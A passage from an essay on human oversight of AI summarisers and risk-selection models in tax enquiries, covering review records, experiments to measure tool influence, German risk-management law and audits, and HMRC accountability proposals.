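Suppose the same R&D claim goes to an officer who has everything described above. The officer first reads the company's report and writes down a view, which needn't be long, and only then opens the summary and the draft refusal.

| Entry | What the officer writes | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why the enquiry is open | A model flagged the claim as similar to claims that officers reduced. It gave no specific reason. I am testing whether the project tried to resolve a technological uncertainty. | Reviewer: did the officer treat the flag as evidence? |
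| Provisional view, 10:40, before opening the summary | Allow the £60,000, provided a specialist agrees that the problem was a hard one. | Reviewer: what did the officer think before seeing the summary and draft? |
| Passages read in the original | All 14 pages. On page 11 the engineers explain why they didn't know whether the two databases would stay consistent. | Taxpayer: did anyone read our engineers' explanation? |
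| Specialist's advice | I sent her the report without the summary or draft. She thinks a competent professional could not readily have solved the problem. | Tribunal: what supported the officer's view of the technology? |
| What the summary added | It lists staff costs up to November. Page 13 gives September as the end of the project. I had missed this. | Reviewer: did the summary change the result, and was it right? |
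| What the draft got wrong | It refuses the claim because the company described no technological uncertainty. Page 11 describes one. | Reviewer: could the tool have made the same mistake in other cases? |
| What I changed and why | I replaced the refusal with a £4,000 reduction, the relief on two months of staff costs after the project ended. Relief allowed: £56,000. | Taxpayer: what exactly do we have to answer? |

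The provisional view is the hardest entry to reconstruct later. The officer started at £60,000, the draft proposed allowing nothing, and the final figure was £56,000. The £4,000 difference came from the summary, and the officer confirmed it on page 13. The figures alone wouldn't show this, because they give a weight of advice of about 0.07, which looks as if the draft moved the officer slightly.

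With this record, a reviewer can start from pages 11 and 13 instead of the summary, and the company can see that the dispute is about two months of wages and reply with timesheets. The record would matter more to a tribunal deciding whether an officer had made a discovery than to one deciding how much tax is due. An officer who found page 11 unconvincing and refused the claim could fill in the same entries, explaining what was wrong with the engineers' account.

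An officer in a hurry could open the summary before writing the "provisional" view, or have a language model write the whole record. Time stamps from the case system would reveal the first shortcut, and a manager who asked a few questions about page 11 would have a fair chance of detecting the second. The record still can't show what the officer would have thought of the claim without the flag, because the flag came first.

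### How an authority could measure influence

An authority could start with logs to learn how its tools influence decisions in general. Its case system can keep each output exactly as the officer saw it, when the officer opened the output and the source documents, and every later edit. In the original R&D case, a log would show that the officer never opened page eleven. A tax authority could also record how often staff override its tools and how many appeals succeed, as a fictional council does for its school-places tool in the UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

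Access logs are easy to keep, but an officer can open a document without reading it, and may do so just to appear thorough if they know that managers check the log.

The authority can test whether officers catch mistakes by planting errors in closed cases. It removes a decisive passage from some of the case summaries and gives the files to officers who haven't seen them before. It also needs to include sound summaries for comparison. Rejecting 60 of 100 summaries with a planted omission is a good result if officers reject only five of 100 sound ones. If they also reject 60 of the sound ones, the test gives no evidence that they can tell the two apart. Officers will probably take more care in a test than in ordinary work, so the authority should assume that the result overstates how well they usually catch errors.

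These methods cover only returns that an officer sees, so the authority also needs random enquiries, including some into returns that the model didn't flag. In the example with Groups A and B, about 3.1% of the unflagged returns in Group A were wrong, compared with 4.5% in Group B. Random enquiries into 2,000 unflagged returns from each group would find about 63 errors in Group A and 91 in Group B, which is reasonable evidence that the model misses more errors in Group B. Enquiries into only 200 from each group would find about six and nine, and chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. But the larger sample would put nearly 3,850 taxpayers with correct returns through an enquiry.

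To measure how a summary affects decisions, an authority can withhold it at random. Suppose it has 800 similar R&D enquiries. A computer randomly assigns 400 of them to have a summary and 400 to have none, and officers work from the full documents in both groups. They adjust 200 claims in the group with summaries (50%) and 160 in the group without (40%), a difference of 10 percentage points. Some difference could arise by chance, so the authority calculates the standard error:

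standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 0.035

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. The summaries probably increased adjustments, though the effect could be small or large. With 100 cases in each group and the same adjustment rates, the interval would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the authority couldn't be confident that the summaries had any effect.

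The 10 points are a net figure, so they don't show which decisions were right. The summaries may have directed officers to costs they would otherwise have missed, or they may have left out the engineers' explanations. To find out, specialists could re-examine a sample of cases from the original documents, without knowing which ones had summaries.

Officers who work on both groups may also learn from the summaries what to look for and apply it in the other cases, which would make the measured effect too small. The authority could avoid this by giving each officer only one kind of case. However, one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the 800 cases would then provide less information and the interval would be wider.

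Even a perfect trial of this kind can't detect the effect of selection, because the authority chose all 800 cases before the computer assigned the summaries. If the model flagged four times as many claims from one region as from another, both groups of 400 would contain roughly the same imbalance, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### Germany's duties for tax risk systems

German law requires some of these checks. A German tax office can issue an income tax assessment without any official looking at the return if its risk management system finds nothing to check. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the German rules, the law that introduced fully automated taxation procedures took effect on 1 January 2017. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets minimum requirements for the risk systems, which appear in English in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter.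 Taxation principles, evidence*:

- random selection must provide enough cases for officials to review comprehensively;
- officials must review the cases that the system picks out for review;
- officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive review themselves;
- the authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

Random selection can expose errors among returns that the system would have let through. An official with the power to select cases can add a return that the system left out, which a manager choosing only from flagged returns can't do. German officials must also consider circumstances that favour the taxpayer, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, explains. That duty would give an official good reason to look for something like page eleven.

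Officials haven't always carried out these duties well. Auditors in one German state found faults in how officials had handled 60% of 488 randomly selected income tax assessments (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). The faults included inadequate fact-finding, so fewer than 60% of the tax bills may have been wrong. Officials had made enquiries to establish the facts in only one case in five. They had skipped simple checks, such as how far someone lived from work, even when the taxpayer's figures looked doubtful. Overall, they had set the tax about €175,000 too low.

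The auditors found that officials checked the random cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones, where they are generally supposed to deal only with the system's prompts. Officials seem to have carried this habit over to the random cases, which should have revealed what the prompts missed.

Missed errors also weaken the regular reviews of the system. Suppose that 5% of returns are wrong, but officials find only half of the errors in a random sample. The measured error rate would then be 2.5%, and the risk system would appear to miss far fewer errors than it does. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz warned that the data might be too unreliable for nationwide decisions about the system. Many files also had too few notes for anyone to follow what the official had done. The state's tax office replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it introduced new training, and that they were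 now changing more assessments.

The state had already cut the share of cases it selects at random from 3% to 2%, the rate in the other German states. Its offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 cases. A smaller sample that officials examined properly might have been more informative.

Bavaria had similar problems. Its finance ministry considered special quality-assurance teams for the random cases but dropped the idea because there was no evidence across the German states that such teams helped. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's audit court, records the auditors' reply that only one state had these teams, so nobody could expect evidence from several. After the ministry reported new training in November 2024, the auditors accepted that it had largely met their concerns. Training is a reasonable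 response to the complaint, but it doesn't show that officials now check the random cases properly.

### Time, delay and secrecy

If reading the full report and writing the record adds an hour to each case, an authority with 5,000 such cases a year needs about three more full-time officers. It should subtract that hour from the time it expects the summariser to save on each case. The extra hour is worth spending when an error could deny a company £60,000 it is owed, but it may be hard to justify for a £200 correction that the taxpayer can easily dispute.

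Taxpayers bear much of the burden of delay. A company waiting months for a specialist's opinion doesn't know whether it will keep its relief. An authority could reserve the full process for refusals and large reductions, and let officers accept straightforward claims after a lighter check. It would then need to re-examine a random sample of the accepted claims to estimate how many bad ones officers had let through.

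Disclosure can help dishonest taxpayers avoid selection, as HMRC argued in *Elsbury*. German law forbids publishing details of a risk system if this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for two German judges' associations, objected to this secrecy when the government proposed it. They thought secret instructions and secret risk systems, together with other parts of the proposal, would transfer too much of the legislature's power to the executive.

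Some of this conflict is avoidable. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance advises public bodies to limit technical detail where people might game a tool, but notes that these bodies may still be able to explain how the tool fits into the decision. It recommends a partly redacted record over none, and estimates that writing one takes three to five hours once a team has the information. An authority could give the officer the full reason for a flag but give the taxpayer only the question that needs an answer.

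A taxpayer who suspects the selection rule itself is unfair still could not test it. Independent auditors could do so if they had access to the system and the files. The German audits are a good precedent, because the auditors exposed serious weaknesses without publishing the selection rules.

### Trained staff, enforceable rights or justification first

HMRC relies mainly on trained caseworkers and human final decisions. It also has internal safeguards that its public statements rarely describe. Members of the Professional Standards Committee were reassured that HMRC already tested models extensively before, during and after deployment, and acknowledged that it was a long way from using AI as Nathwani's paper had imagined. HMRC can improve internal procedures quickly, without waiting for Parliament. But it hasn't published its checklists for developing AI, and a taxpayer has no remedy if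 staff ignore them, as Tax Adviser points out.

Nathwani's discussion paper for the Tax Law Review Committee argues for safeguards that taxpayers can enforce. The paper is dated September 2024. The Tax Adviser article says September 2025, which must be a mistake because the article itself appeared in June 2025. Nathwani proposes either tax-specific AI legislation or an HMRC AI Charter, and expects the government to prefer the charter. Either would require HMRC to:

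- test AI before using it, and continue testing during a transition period;
- audit it every year, including its effect on under-represented taxpayers;
- tell taxpayers when it uses AI in automated decision-making that directly affects them, and explain the result in their case.

Under Nathwani's broad definition of automated decision-making, the duty to notify taxpayers could apply to an AI-generated summary, though HMRC might argue that a summary has no direct effect on anyone.

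The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Marano v HMRC* (2024) has strengthened the case for legislation. Tax Adviser reports that Lady Justice Asplin said section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which covers computers doing officers' work, "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". HMRC can still argue that an officer who uses an AI summary makes the decision personally and doesn't need section 103. It would find it much harder to defend a discretionary decision that a model made alone.

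If an enforceable right were breached, a fresh decision by an officer who starts from the original documents would usually be a better remedy than cancelling the assessment. If any missing entry in a review record cancelled an assessment, some taxpayers would escape tax that they clearly owed.

Green's objection is more fundamental. He argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt, and can shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. In Detroit, after a false facial recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A tax authority would similarly shift the blame if it disciplined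 the officer who signed the R&D refusal but kept the ten-minute limit for reading reports.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If officials trust an algorithm only because they expect people to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

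Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't look up the answer, but a tax officer can often check a summary or draft against invoices and reports. Human review is therefore more likely to work in a tax enquiry than Green's general conclusion suggests. His argument is much stronger for the models that select cases, because even an excellent officer can't correct a decision to leave a return unexamined.

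Green's order is right for a summariser that officers don't yet use on live cases, and the evidence he asks for is not hard to collect. HMRC could test its R&D summariser with planted omissions in closed cases, and then withhold summaries at random during a limited live trial. It could publish both results without telling fraudsters how it selects claims. Public approval would be harder to get for a risk model with secret rules, but independent auditors could examine it and report to Parliament before HMRC used it.
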